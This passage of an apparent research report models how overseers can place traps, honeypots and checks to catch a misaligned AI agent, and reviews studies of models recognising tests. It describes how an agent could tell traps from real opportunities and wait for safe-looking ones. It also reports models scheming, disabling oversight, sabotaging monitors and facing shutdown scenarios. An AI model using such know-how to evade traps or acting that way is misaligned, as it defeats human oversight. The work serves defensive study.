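A trap is also wasted if it doesn't look valuable enough. Suppose there are three real targets worth 10 and one trap. An attacker that sees three or four apparent 10s and picks one at random can expect at least 6.67, even if one of them is the trap. It therefore never needs to consider a target that looks worth less than 6.67, so a trap disguised as a 5 would do nothing.

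The best disguise for a new trap depends on the traps already in place. Suppose there are two real credentials, worth 10 and 8 to the agent, and the agent knows this. Without traps, it takes the 10. A first trap disguised as a 10 makes each apparent 10 worth only 5 on average, so the agent takes the 8 instead. Disguising a second trap as a 10 would change nothing, because the agent would still take the 8. Disguising it as an 8 would make each apparent 8 worth only 4 on average, so the most the agent could expect would fall from 8 to 5.

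| Traps | Best disguises | Agent's best expectation | Expectation if all look like 10s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | one 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | one 10, one 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | two 10s, one 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | two 10s, two 8s | 3.3 | 8 |
| 5 | three 10s, two 8s | 2.7 | 8 |

The rule is the same as for coverage: each new trap goes wherever the agent's expectation is currently highest.

Pibil and colleagues found the same pattern in larger games, with five real servers worth between 1 and 4 and up to five honeypots. The attacker knew only how likely each combination of real values was, so the defender could randomize the disguises to make them harder to predict. When the defender disguised every honeypot as a 4, it gained almost nothing from any honeypot after the first, but under the equilibrium strategy the attacker's payoff kept falling as honeypots were added. The equilibrium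 strategy almost never imitated the least valuable servers, and it gradually shifted towards lower values as the number of honeypots grew. With as many honeypots as real servers, an attacker choosing at random did nearly as well as one playing its best strategy, so the apparent values were no longer useful to it. The games were this small because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of machines.

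If the agent also loses something by taking a trap, the defender can deter the agent, but the share of traps must reach the break-even rate separately at each apparent value. Suppose there are 100 real credentials worth 10 and 100 worth 8, and the agent loses 5 if caught. The defender needs 200 traps that look like 10s and 160 that look like 8s. If all 360 looked like 10s, the overall trap rate would still be 64%, but the agent could take the 8s without risk.

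### Choosing between another trap and another check

The two kinds of tripwire can be compared by how much each lowers the agent's expected payoff. Consider a group of opportunities that look equally valuable. Each real one is worth v to the agent, being caught costs L, and E is the agent's average payoff across the whole group, including traps and checked opportunities. A check that never misses turns an opportunity worth v into one worth −L, a change of v + L. A trap adds an opportunity worth −L to a group that averages E, so it pulls the average down in proportion to E + L. In a large group, one check therefore does the work of

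(v + L) / (E + L)

traps. With v at 10 and L at 5, a check is worth one trap when the defender has done nothing yet and E is still 10. It is worth 1.5 traps once E has fallen to 5, and three traps at the break-even point, where E is 0.

A defender should make this comparison at the level it wants to reach, not at its current level. Suppose it wants to deter the agent from misusing 100 such opportunities, and a check takes twice the resources of a trap. Traps look better at first, because each does as much as a check for half the resources. If the defender adds traps until checks become the better choice, it will set 100 traps and then need about 33 checks, using as many resources as 167 traps. Using only checks from the start would take 67 checks, equivalent to about 133 traps. Using only traps would take 200.

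If checks catch only half of misuse, each check is worth 1.5 traps at break-even but takes the resources of two, so the defender should use traps. When opportunities differ in value, the defender should assign both traps and checks first to the group where the agent's expectation is highest.

### Newer models for placing honeypots

In the models above, the defender chooses once. In *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Park and Dagher, 2025), the defender can move its honeypots as it learns about its attackers. The attackers cross a computer network step by step towards valuable machines, and their skill limits which connections they can use. After each round, the defender uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the attackers from the techniques it has seen, then works out a new placement.

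A machine on the way to a target gets part of the target's value, and that part shrinks with distance. In Park and Dagher's main setting, each step multiplies the value by 0.4, so a machine two steps from a target worth 20 is worth 3.2, just above the honeypot's cost of 3. The modeller has to choose this multiplier, and the result can depend heavily on it. When it was 0.3 or less, the best plan was to place no honeypots.

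In simulations of seven pairs of attackers on a 15-machine network, the defender eventually stopped every attacker. But in all five pairs that included a highly skilled attacker, that attacker reached its target in the first round, and in two of them it succeeded again in the second. On a 100-machine network, the method generally beat both random placement and putting honeypots on the most valuable machines. With only one honeypot, it sometimes did worse than either, because it began by treating all attacker types as equally likely and its first placement could miss the important paths. Learning from early attacks is therefore better suited to a defender who can tolerate a few losses than to one facing sabotage that could do lasting damage in a single act.

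Networks can also change while the defender is protecting them. *Honeypot Allocation for Cyber Deception in Dynamic Tactical Networks* (Sayed, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studies military networks in which machines drop out as they move. The defender looks two changes ahead when it places honeypots. In simulations with 20 machines, the attacker gained less against this defender than against one that considered only the current network, and gained most against one that placed honeypots at random. With 50 machines, looking ahead helped most at the start and made no difference once no more changes were possible. An AI agent's opportunities also change, for example when operators give it new tools or permissions, so a defender might plan its traps around changes it knows are coming.

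*Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) fine-tunes language models to place honeypots in changing networks, and *Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception* (2026) coordinates false signals across computer systems and the physical world.

Park and Dagher tested their methods only against simulated attackers that behave as the models assume, as did Sayed and colleagues. Sayed and colleagues also gave their attacker no option to back off, so their results are about diverting an attacker and can't show whether honeypots would deter one.

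### Allocating AI oversight

Kim and colleagues propose using security games to oversee AI during training, evaluation and deployment. One of them, Milind Tambe, also worked on the airport and air marshal systems.

In training, the targets are pieces of data. People who rate a model's answers could deliberately corrupt the ratings, and the paper cites evidence that corrupting 1–5% of this data can noticeably change a model's behaviour. The defender would commit to a random pattern of audits that focuses on the most influential ratings. In evaluation, the targets are fields such as coding, medicine and law, and the defender divides its reviewers among them according to how likely and how serious failures are in each. In deployment, the defender assigns models to tasks, assuming that failures will come where the assigned model is weakest.

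The attackers in these games are malicious raters, outsiders who exploit lightly checked areas, or simply the worst possible failure. Kim and colleagues say they want to focus on people and institutions "rather than attributing agency to the AI model itself". The mathematics would be the same with a misaligned agent as the attacker, but Kim and colleagues don't defend that substitution. Their proposal is a research agenda with no experiments, so it offers no evidence yet that such an allocation would beat a simpler one.

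The main obstacle, as Kim and colleagues recognize, is estimating the payoffs. An airport has a fixed number of terminals, and experts can at least rank them. But people give language models open-ended tasks, failures can be subtle or delayed, and the payoffs may shift as models and their uses change. Payoffs are also hard to estimate in computer security, where the attackers are much more familiar. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) criticizes earlier deception games for using arbitrary constants as payoffs, unconnected to standard vulnerability scores or financial losses. *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that several of these games, including the one by Pibil and colleagues, ignore the players' uncertainty about their payoffs. The problem is worse for a misaligned AI agent, because the payoffs that matter most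 are the agent's own, and the defender may not know its goals.

Misjudging what a target is worth to the agent can make a carefully calculated split worse than a crude one. In the example with one reviewer, suppose that customer records are worth 6 to the agent, not 2. The calculated split covers them only 5% of the time, so the agent can expect about 5.5 from misusing them, compared with 5 under an equal split. The calculated split is most vulnerable where the defender thinks there is little to protect, because it puts the least coverage there.

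A defender unsure of the targets' values can plan for the highest value it considers plausible for each one. If the customer records might be worth anything from 2 to 6, it should plan for 6, which gives a split of about 46%, 27% and 27%. The agent can then expect no more than 3.05, whatever the records are worth. If they are worth only 2, the defender has given up some protection, since it could have held the agent to 1.66.

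## Making traps resemble real opportunities

The calculations so far assume that the agent can't tell a trap from a real opportunity of the same apparent value. But most traps differ from real opportunities in some way that the agent might notice.

### The signalling game

In a signalling game, a sender knows a hidden fact and a receiver sees only a signal of it. Here the defender is the sender. It knows which opportunities are traps and partly controls how each one looks. The agent is the receiver. It sees only an opportunity's appearance, uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely a trap is, and chooses its best reply. In equilibrium, the agent's beliefs must also match how often traps and real opportunities look that way.

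Game theorists sort the equilibria by how much the signal reveals. In a pooling equilibrium, each appearance is equally common among traps and real opportunities, so the agent learns nothing from it. In a separating equilibrium, all the traps look one way and all the real opportunities another, so the agent can tell them apart. In a partly separating equilibrium, some appearances are more common among traps than among real opportunities, so the agent can improve its guess without becoming certain.

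Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security*, model a defender who can disguise honeypots as ordinary systems, or ordinary systems as honeypots. According to the survey by Pawlick and colleagues, this game has no separating equilibrium, because the defender never wants to reveal which systems are which. If attackers could trust that every ordinary-looking system was real, the defender would gain by making a honeypot look ordinary. It does have pooling equilibria, and partly separating ones in which the defender does best by revealing some information about which systems are real.

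### The price of an imperfect trap

Flawed traps may also partly reveal which opportunities are real. Suppose some cue appears on 80% of traps and 20% of real opportunities. In the running example, where the agent gains 10 from unnoticed misuse and loses 40 if caught, 25 traps were enough to protect 100 real opportunities, but with the cue they no longer are. The cue appears on 20 traps and 20 real opportunities, and the agent leaves those 40 alone. Only 5 of the 85 opportunities without the cue are traps, or about 6%. This is far below the break-even rate of 20%, so the agent misuses the other 80.

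To deter the agent, the defender has to make traps 20% of the opportunities that look safe because they lack the cue. There are 80 real opportunities without the cue, so the defender needs 20 traps without it. Only one trap in five lacks the cue, so the defender needs 100 traps in total, and the required trap rate rises from 20% to 50%.

In general, the number of traps needed per real opportunity is

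g / (L × λ),

where λ is the chance of seeing no cue on a trap divided by the chance of seeing none on a real opportunity. (This λ measures the quality of the disguise. It is unrelated to the detection probability in the earlier formula for monitoring.) Here λ is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the defender needs four times as many traps as it would with a perfect disguise. If every trap shows the cue, λ is 0 and no number of traps is enough.

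The table shows what happens as the defender improves its traps, with the cue still on 20% of real opportunities.

| Traps showing the cue | λ | Traps needed | Value of each trap, compared with the crudest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 100 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 50 | 2 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 34 | 3 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 25 | 4 |

A defender should therefore be willing to spend up to four times as much on a trap that matches a real opportunity as on one of the crudest traps.

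Removing the cue from all traps would be a mistake, because the agent could then safely misuse the 20 real opportunities that show it. The defender should match the flaws of real opportunities as well as their good points. As with traps disguised as targets of different value, the trap rate has to reach break-even separately for each appearance that the agent can distinguish.

Several small flaws can add up to a large one. With two independent cues like this one, 4% of traps and 64% of real opportunities show neither, so λ falls to 1/16 and the defender needs 400 traps. These figures assume an agent that notices every cue and knows how common it is. Measuring how often actual models recognize traps tests whether they come close to that.

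### Deception that leaks evidence

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector to the signalling game. The detector is more likely to raise an alarm when the sender's signal is false than when it is true. It can represent a tool that the receiver uses or the sender's own tendency to give itself away.

In the paper's main example, real systems normally look active because people use them, while honeypots look idle. The defender can disguise a honeypot by running a program that makes it look active, or disguise a real system as idle by limiting its visible activity. The attacker's detector catches 90% of these disguises but raises a false alarm on 30% of undisguised systems. The outcome depends on the share of systems that are honeypots.

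| Share of honeypots | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Makes everything look active, or everything idle | Attacks everything |
| 9–19% | Makes everything look active | Attacks everything, whatever the detector shows |
| 19–67% | Disguises some systems and not others | Trusts appearances unless there is an alarm |
| 67–83% | Makes everything look idle | Attacks nothing |
| Above 83% | Makes everything look active, or everything idle | Attacks nothing |

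The middle range of honeypot shares has no pooling equilibrium. At a share of 28%, for example, the defender makes about half its honeypots look active and about 9% of its real systems look idle. About 83% of the time, the attacker responds to an alarm by doing the opposite of what the system's appearance suggests.

The rule for imperfect traps accounts for the two upper boundaries. In this example, the attacker is 15 better off attacking a real system than leaving it alone, and 22 worse off attacking a honeypot. With no detector, it would stop attacking once honeypots made up 41% of systems. If the defender makes its honeypots look active, the attacker is reassured when its detector raises no alarm, which happens on 10% of honeypots and 70% of real systems. That makes λ 1/7 and raises the share of honeypots needed to deter it to 83%. If the defender instead makes its real systems look idle,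 the attacker is reassured by an alarm, which occurs on 30% of honeypots and 90% of real systems. Then λ is 1/3 and a share of 67% is enough.

Better detectors widen the range in which pooling fails, and the type of error they make also matters. When guessing right is equally valuable for both kinds of system, a detector that catches most deception but raises many false alarms pushes the defender towards honest signals. A detector that avoids false alarms but misses a lot of deception has the opposite effect. In numerical experiments, the attacker did best with a detector that made both kinds of error equally often.

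More surprisingly, the defender sometimes benefits when the attacker has a better detector. In the honeypot example, when 40% of the systems were honeypots, the defender did best against the least accurate of three detectors, but when only 10% were, it did best against the most accurate. With so few honeypots, an attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything, while an attacker with a good detector avoids the systems it flags, including some real ones.

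The same thing happens in the running example. With only 10 traps, an agent that can't read the cue takes all 110 opportunities, so it misuses 100 real ones and hits all 10 traps. An agent that can read the cue avoids the 8 traps and 20 real opportunities that show it, so it misuses 80 and hits 2 traps. Its total payoff rises from 600 to 720 even though it misuses fewer opportunities. Hitting fewer traps is bad for a defender that wants to catch the agent, however. With 26 traps, the cue only harms the defender, because an agent that couldn't read it would misuse nothing.

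### When real systems cannot change their appearance

In both of these models the defender can change how its real systems look. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that it can't, because an ordinary machine's work determines how active it looks. The defender chooses only how many honeypots there are and how many of them look active. This is closer to setting traps for an AI agent, because the agent's real opportunities come from real work.

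In one numerical example, the attacker gains 30 by attacking a real machine that looks active and 10 by attacking one that looks quiet. If the machine is a honeypot, the attacker instead loses 110 if it looks active and 20 if it looks quiet. The defender loses 5 by keeping a honeypot and another 80 by making it look active. When the attacker goes for a honeypot, the defender gains 100 if it looks active and 10 if it looks quiet, largely in information.

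Let γ be the share of real machines that look active. The equilibrium changes form at two thresholds, the first of which is a honeypot share of

3γ / (3γ + 11).

When half the real machines look active, the thresholds are 12% and 28%.

| Share of honeypots | Honeypots | Attacks on active-looking machines | Attacks on quiet-looking machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | All look active | 100% | 100% |
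| 12–28% | Some look active, some quiet | 90% | 100% |
| Above 28% | Some look active, some quiet | 80% | None |

Both thresholds are break-even rates. Suppose there are 50 active and 50 quiet real machines. To make attacks on active-looking machines unprofitable, the defender needs 30 honeypots for every 110 active real machines, or about 14 for these 50. Doing the same for the quiet machines takes another 25. The defender reaches the first threshold when it has enough honeypots for the active-looking group, and the second when it has enough for both groups.

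The best share of honeypots always lies at one of the two thresholds. Attack rates stay constant between thresholds, so the value of an extra honeypot does too. Below the second threshold, each extra honeypot's benefit exceeds its expense, so the defender should keep adding them until the attacker's behaviour changes. Above it, extra honeypots add expense without benefit. In Xu and colleagues' example, their formulas show that the higher threshold remains better even when 100% of real machines look active, although they report that the lower one becomes better above 79%. At 85%, the formulas give a loss of 33.5 per real machine at the lower threshold and 28.7 at the higher one.

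Attackers keep attacking active-looking machines even above the second threshold because this defender can't commit to keeping its honeypots active. If the attacks stopped, the defender would stop making its honeypots look active to save the 80, and looking active would then prove that a machine was real. The attack rate settles at 80/100, which is what the defender loses by making a honeypot look active divided by what it gains when an attacker falls for it. This ratio corresponds to c/b in the inspection game.

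Commitment would help the defender here too. With the same 100 real machines, it could commit to 14 active-looking honeypots and 26 quiet ones, which would make every attack unprofitable. It would then spend about 13 per real machine and suffer no attacks, compared with a loss of about 18 in the equilibrium at the higher threshold.

Xu and colleagues also prove, as their other main result, that the two sides can learn their way to the equilibrium the defender wants through fictitious play, in which each side assumes that the other will keep acting as it has on average so far and chooses its best reply to that average. This holds if the defender sets the honeypot share slightly to one side of the threshold, because more than one equilibrium is possible exactly at the threshold. The proof also excludes one value of γ, which is 25% in the example. In a simulation with γ at 50% and a honeypot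 share of 28.9%, the attack rates settled at the predicted 80% and zero after roughly 10,000 rounds.

This gives some reassurance that neither side needs to calculate the equilibrium in advance. But the theorem assumes that the attacker already knows the honeypot share and γ, and considers only the current round. A defender facing an AI agent also may not survive the thousands of attacks it takes for behaviour to settle.

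### Making real opportunities look like traps

If the defender can change the real opportunities, it can add the cue to them instead of removing it from the traps. In the running example, 20 of the 25 traps show the cue. If the defender adds it to 60 real opportunities, so that 80 of the 100 show it, the trap rate is 20% both among opportunities with the cue and among those without it, and the defender no longer needs the 75 extra traps.

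A defender with too few traps to deter the agent everywhere can also use this method. If 8 of its 10 traps show the cue, it can put the cue on up to 31 real opportunities and the agent will leave all of them alone. Putting the cue on more would fail, because an adaptive agent knows how many of the opportunities that look like traps really are traps. No disguise can deter the agent everywhere with fewer than one trap for every four real opportunities.

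*Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Custy and Duong, 2007) proposed the method for ordinary computers and compared it to vaccination. A computer would carry harmless signs of being a honeypot so that attackers would go elsewhere. The paper models the attacker's decision in terms of time. Suppose breaking into a computer takes about half an hour and a honeypot is worth a fifth as much to the attacker as an ordinary machine. An attacker that comes to think there is a 50% chance the computer is a honeypot should then give up if more than about 60% of the work remains.

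Attackers may respond by checking whether an apparent honeypot is genuine. In the same example, if fake honeypots make up 10% of all machines, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 26 seconds, and Rowe and colleagues doubt that anyone could devise a check that fast. They expect attackers to find checking worthwhile once fakes reach 50%. In the calculation above, 80 of the 100 opportunities showing the cue were real, so an agent would have good reason to look for another difference between real opportunities and traps. If it found one, the disguise would fail.

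The experimental evidence that attackers avoid recognizable honeypots is weak. Rowe and colleagues put a small network of honeypots on the internet and recorded attacks over 46 weeks, making it more obvious over time what the machines were. Attacks became fewer and less varied. The signs may have scared attackers away, but a simpler explanation is that new machines attract attention for a few weeks and then lose it, and the researchers call their results inconclusive. The experiment also didn't test whether the signs would protect a machine that people were using, since the machines were all honeypots.

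Disguising real assets as traps has drawbacks that setting traps does not. Some of the signs that Rowe and colleagues suggest, such as delayed responses, would slow honest users down. The defender can also copy only the cues it knows about, so any flaw it has overlooked will still distinguish its traps from everything else.

### The cost of realism

The table of imperfect traps shows how many cruder traps a defender should give up, at most, for a better disguise. Other models compare the resources needed for a convincing test with the harm it could prevent. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a simple game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI before deciding whether to deploy it. Both sides get 0 if the evaluator doesn't deploy the AI. If the evaluator does, a misaligned AI gets 1 for misbehaving, and the evaluator gets 1 if the AI behaves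 and −1 if it doesn't.

Suppose a good deployment is worth 1 to the evaluator, a deployment in which the AI misbehaves is worth −1, and catching the AI in the test is worth 0. A misaligned AI that recognises the test behaves during it and misbehaves afterwards, so the evaluator gets −1. If the AI can't tell the test from deployment, it has to misbehave with the same probability in both, and its best choice is one half. It then passes half the time and misbehaves in half of the deployments that follow, so the evaluator averages 0. If there is a 10% chance that the AI is misaligned, the evaluator can expect 0.8 with a test that a misaligned AI would recognise and 0.9 with one it couldn't tell from deployment. Making the test realistic is therefore worth up to 0.1 to the evaluator.

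*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) considers the most informative test possible, in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate another and learn exactly what it will do. Even this test follows the same rule as checks in the inspection game: the more payoff it uses up, the higher the risk of misconduct must be to justify it. A follow-up, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), studies players whose random choices the simulator can't predict. Traps are more like the follow-up's case, because an agent that randomises may ignore one trap and still misuse the next real opportunity.

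Realistic traps are easiest to make when the defender can reuse real material. Rowe and colleagues made false file listings by automatically combining the names of real directories on their school's website. When 14 students and staff had to choose between a real listing and a false one, they were right 54% of the time, which is no better than chance at that sample size. They were right 64% of the time when the fakes were technical paragraphs spliced together from a real document.

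Vojta argues in an essay on the limits of testing AI systems that the situations most worth protecting may take too many resources to imitate. The defender's main remedy is to build traps from its own work and data. For example, an AI company that already uses models in its research has real code, tasks and correspondence to put in a trap, whereas an outside tester would have to invent them. The company still has to cut the trap off from real consequences without leaving a sign of it, which becomes harder as the work becomes more complex.

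## Measuring whether agents recognise traps and avoid them

To avoid a trap, an agent must be able to tell it from a real opportunity, consider whether it might be a trap, and leave it alone if it suspects so. Suppose an agent can recognise 80% of the defender's traps when it looks for them, but looks only half the time and ignores a quarter of its suspicions. It then avoids 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 30%, of the traps and triggers the other 70%. An adaptive agent always looks and always acts on what it finds, so it would avoid 80%.

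Most of the evidence comes from research on evaluation awareness. Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. They bring up the possibility of a test unprompted much less often, and recognising one doesn't always change how they behave.

### Recognising a test when asked

To measure recognition, researchers usually show a model, called the judge, a transcript (a record of a conversation or work session) and ask whether it came from a test. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. If a judge rates three tests 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real cases 0.5 and 0.2, the test has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

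Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts for *EvalDetectBench*, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The study covered 13 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and the real cases were mostly public records of chats and coding sessions. Each of 12 judge models answered up to five questions about a transcript, and the model's rating was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separated tests from real use, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. It rose with every newer model from the same company, from 0.76 to 0.89 at Anthropic, 0.78 to 0.83 at OpenAI and 0.76 to 0.87 at Google. If that trend has continued, later models such as GPT-6 Astra would score higher.

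These scores allow a rough estimate of how many more traps are needed. If the ratings of tests and of real cases follow bell curves of equal width, a judge with an AUROC of 0.89 that wrongly flags 20% of real cases correctly flags about 81% of tests. That nearly matches the 80% cue in the previous section, which quadrupled the number of traps needed. With an AUROC of 0.76 and the same error rate on real cases, the judge would flag about 56% of tests, and about 1.8 times as many traps would be needed.

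A patient agent can do better by waiting for the opportunities that look safest. Under the same assumption, if an agent with an AUROC of 0.89 acted only on the safest-looking tenth of real opportunities, about one trap in 800 would look as safe to it. That figure depends heavily on the shape of the curves, but because the AUROC averages over all pairs of traps and real opportunities, it can hide a small group of real ones that no trap resembles.

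Li and colleagues also found two biases in how earlier studies measured recognition. First, ratings of real cases depended partly on which model had produced the transcript. When six models each judged transcripts from all six, every judge rated the ones from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The source model accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings of real cases, when it should have accounted for none. A defender whose traps feature one model and whose real sessions feature another would partly be measuring the difference between the models. Second, a set of questions chosen to work well on one model can lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each judge, using a fifth of the data. The wording also mattered for a single judge. On two of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the motive behind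 the task, but did so about 90% of the time when asked where the task came from.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes the judge answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The assumption is awkward for tripwires because a misaligned agent would benefit if its operators thought their traps were convincing.

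A model that seems to recognise tests may mostly be recognising their format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested whether 37 smaller open-weight models could tell tests from real requests. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Nayan and colleagues then used prompts in which both tests and real requests could look like benchmark questions or casual chat, so the format no longer gave away the answer. The best score fell to 0.622. One model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing, so it had mostly been recognising the format.

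### Choosing what to compare the traps with

Little effort goes into making benchmarks look like real work, so the scores above don't show how well models would recognise a carefully made trap. The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests, described in the first section, look more like real work. To check their realism, Souly and colleagues summarised the tasks in records of their own staff's sessions with a coding assistant, then reran those tasks in their simulation. They showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was the test. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all of them could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions.

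In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used the same kind of comparison to improve tests run with Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and simulates the users and software for the model under test. In five of their scenarios, a coding assistant had to fix a bug but could pass the final check only by cheating. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would mistake the simulated session for the real one in 50% of pairs. It did so in only 4.6% of pairs when the simulating model invented everything, and in 32.8% when that model could copy real instructions, tool descriptions and code.

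If a judge rates each session separately and then picks the more test-like one in each pair, its accuracy on pairs equals its AUROC. Paired and single-session results can therefore go on one scale, although seeing both sessions at once may make the task easier.

| Simulated session | Judge | Picks the test correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging, everything invented (Kissane and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% |
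| Debugging, with real instructions, tools and code (Kissane and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% |
| Shutdown threat, rewritten, with real material (Kissane and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% |
| Routine coding tasks (Souly and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 preview | 62% |

In the shutdown scenario, the model learned that its operators were about to shut it down and had a chance to prevent it. Using real material made almost no difference until the researchers rewrote the scenario itself. Souly and colleagues distinguish between suspicion caused by the environment, such as an unnatural reply from a simulated tool, and suspicion caused by the task. A better simulation can remove the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable because a chance to sabotage safety research is unusual, and a model may reasonably suspect it wherever it comes up.

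That second kind of suspicion is less of a problem for a defender than it seems. Souly and colleagues note that a model that is suspicious of a task in a test should be equally suspicious of it in real use. If an agent believes every chance at sabotage is a test, it will leave the real chances alone too, as it did in the previous section when the defender made real opportunities look like traps. Sonnet 4.5 made this kind of mistake when Kissane and colleagues gave it pairs of real transcripts, tending to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests.

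Comparing traps with routine work therefore overstates how well an agent can tell traps from real opportunities of the same kind. A fairer comparison uses real work that offers an equally serious chance to misbehave, which AI companies have. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, an account of Google's tests, describes giving models tasks in the company's real safety research code. One task was to review an upgrade to a monitor that watches models like the one doing the review. The researchers planted no flaws, because the task already offered a chance to weaken the monitor.

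### Suspecting a trap without being asked

To find out whether models bring up the possibility of a test unprompted, researchers search their answers and the reasoning they write before answering. In Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% and 17.1%, although it was at least as good as Sonnet 4.5 at identifying the same scenarios as tests when asked. These counts include passing remarks, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the testers could not see its reasoning.

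Google's researchers found that their real coding tasks rarely made Gemini models suspicious. Most of the suspicion came from extra instructions they had added to give the models hidden goals. When asked why the UK tests had found so much more suspicion, one researcher suggested that the Google tasks were more realistic and that Claude models are more suspicious than Gemini models. The researchers had not asked their models to compare sessions. One of them expected this to give higher figures, but considered those a loose upper bound, because a model can spot a test much more easily when told that one of two sessions is a test.

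A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models for signs that they distinguish tests from real use. They recorded each model's activity on 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other announced an AI evaluator. They took the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt as a direction, and scored new prompts by how far the activity they produced lay along it. At the best layer of every model, this score separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7.

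Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model and used another model to check them for hints of test awareness. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Across prompts, the correlation between the internal score and the written hints never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did just as well. Yet in experiments on four of the models, pushing the activity towards the "test" side could make them mention tests more often, so the signal can affect what they write.

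The internal score may still measure something simpler than awareness. Benchmark questions and everyday chats differ in topic and style, and a model could register those differences without inferring that it is being tested. Some layers also scored below chance. A defender can use such a score as a warning that the traps differ from real work, but not as proof that the agent has recognised them.

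Prompting can make agents much better at recognising traps. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an AI hacking tool called Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included clues about them, and in 19% when it did not. An adaptive agent would have worked out in advance what to look for, so the higher figure is a better estimate of how well it would do.

### Acting on the suspicion

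Researchers can isolate this last step by telling a model that it is in a test. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, added a note saying this to 199 harmful requests and put them to four models in English and five Indian languages. The note raised refusals by 13.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 points for a note saying only that the company logs responses to improve its service. The test note also raised refusals of harmless requests, but by only 3.9 points.

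It isn't clear that the models were reasoning about tests. Nayan and colleagues added several labels to harmful requests and tried them on 35 models. Without a label, the models complied 18% of the time. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance by 4.8 percentage points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. If models were careful because they believed they were being tested, these two labels should have had opposite effects. Both may have made the request sound more serious.

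Refusing a harmful request is also different from passing up a chance to sabotage. *AutoHoney* describes a system that automatically puts traps into production codebases, the code behind software in actual use, and the researchers ran it on four of them. Each trap gave a coding agent a chance to pursue its own goal, for example by disabling an oversight mechanism while tidying up code. Since current models may have no such goal, the researchers supplied one in the agent's instructions, in planted documents or in hints in the code.

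Almost any goal could lead agents to scheme. Those told to promote mechanical pencils or library funding did so at substantial rates, as did those with environmental goals. Having a goal, the severity of the threat to it and the scope of the task all strongly predicted scheming, while urgency made little difference. Agents that recognised a test usually behaved better, but some misbehaved anyway.

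The Google tests suggest one reason for the exceptions. No Gemini model sabotaged anything without added prompts. With those prompts, some models schemed more when they suspected a test, because they assumed that the test measured their ability to scheme or that the testers expected them to play a self-preserving AI. In separate simulated scenarios, Gemini models misbehaved about 2–3% of the time. There too, recognising the test usually made them safer but sometimes made them misbehave, for instance because they thought they had to pass a test of deception.

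An agent that takes a trap because it thinks the testers want it to is following instructions as it understands them. A misaligned agent has an incentive to avoid traps, because being caught would prevent it from pursuing its goal later. The exceptions are therefore weak evidence that a misaligned agent would take traps it had recognised. More direct evidence that suspicion improves behaviour comes from experiments cited in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), in which reasoning about being in a test could reduce covert misconduct, and removing that reasoning could increase it.

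### AI attackers that name a trap and take it

Studies of AI hackers seem to point the other way. *Honeyquest* (2024) introduced a questionnaire that measures how enticing traps are to human attackers. Prinos, Brush and Denton, of the security company Horizon3.ai, gave it to 21 AI models in "Honeyquest for LLMs" (2026), and the company's white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises the results. The models saw 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and server logs, and marked which lines they would attack and which looked like traps.

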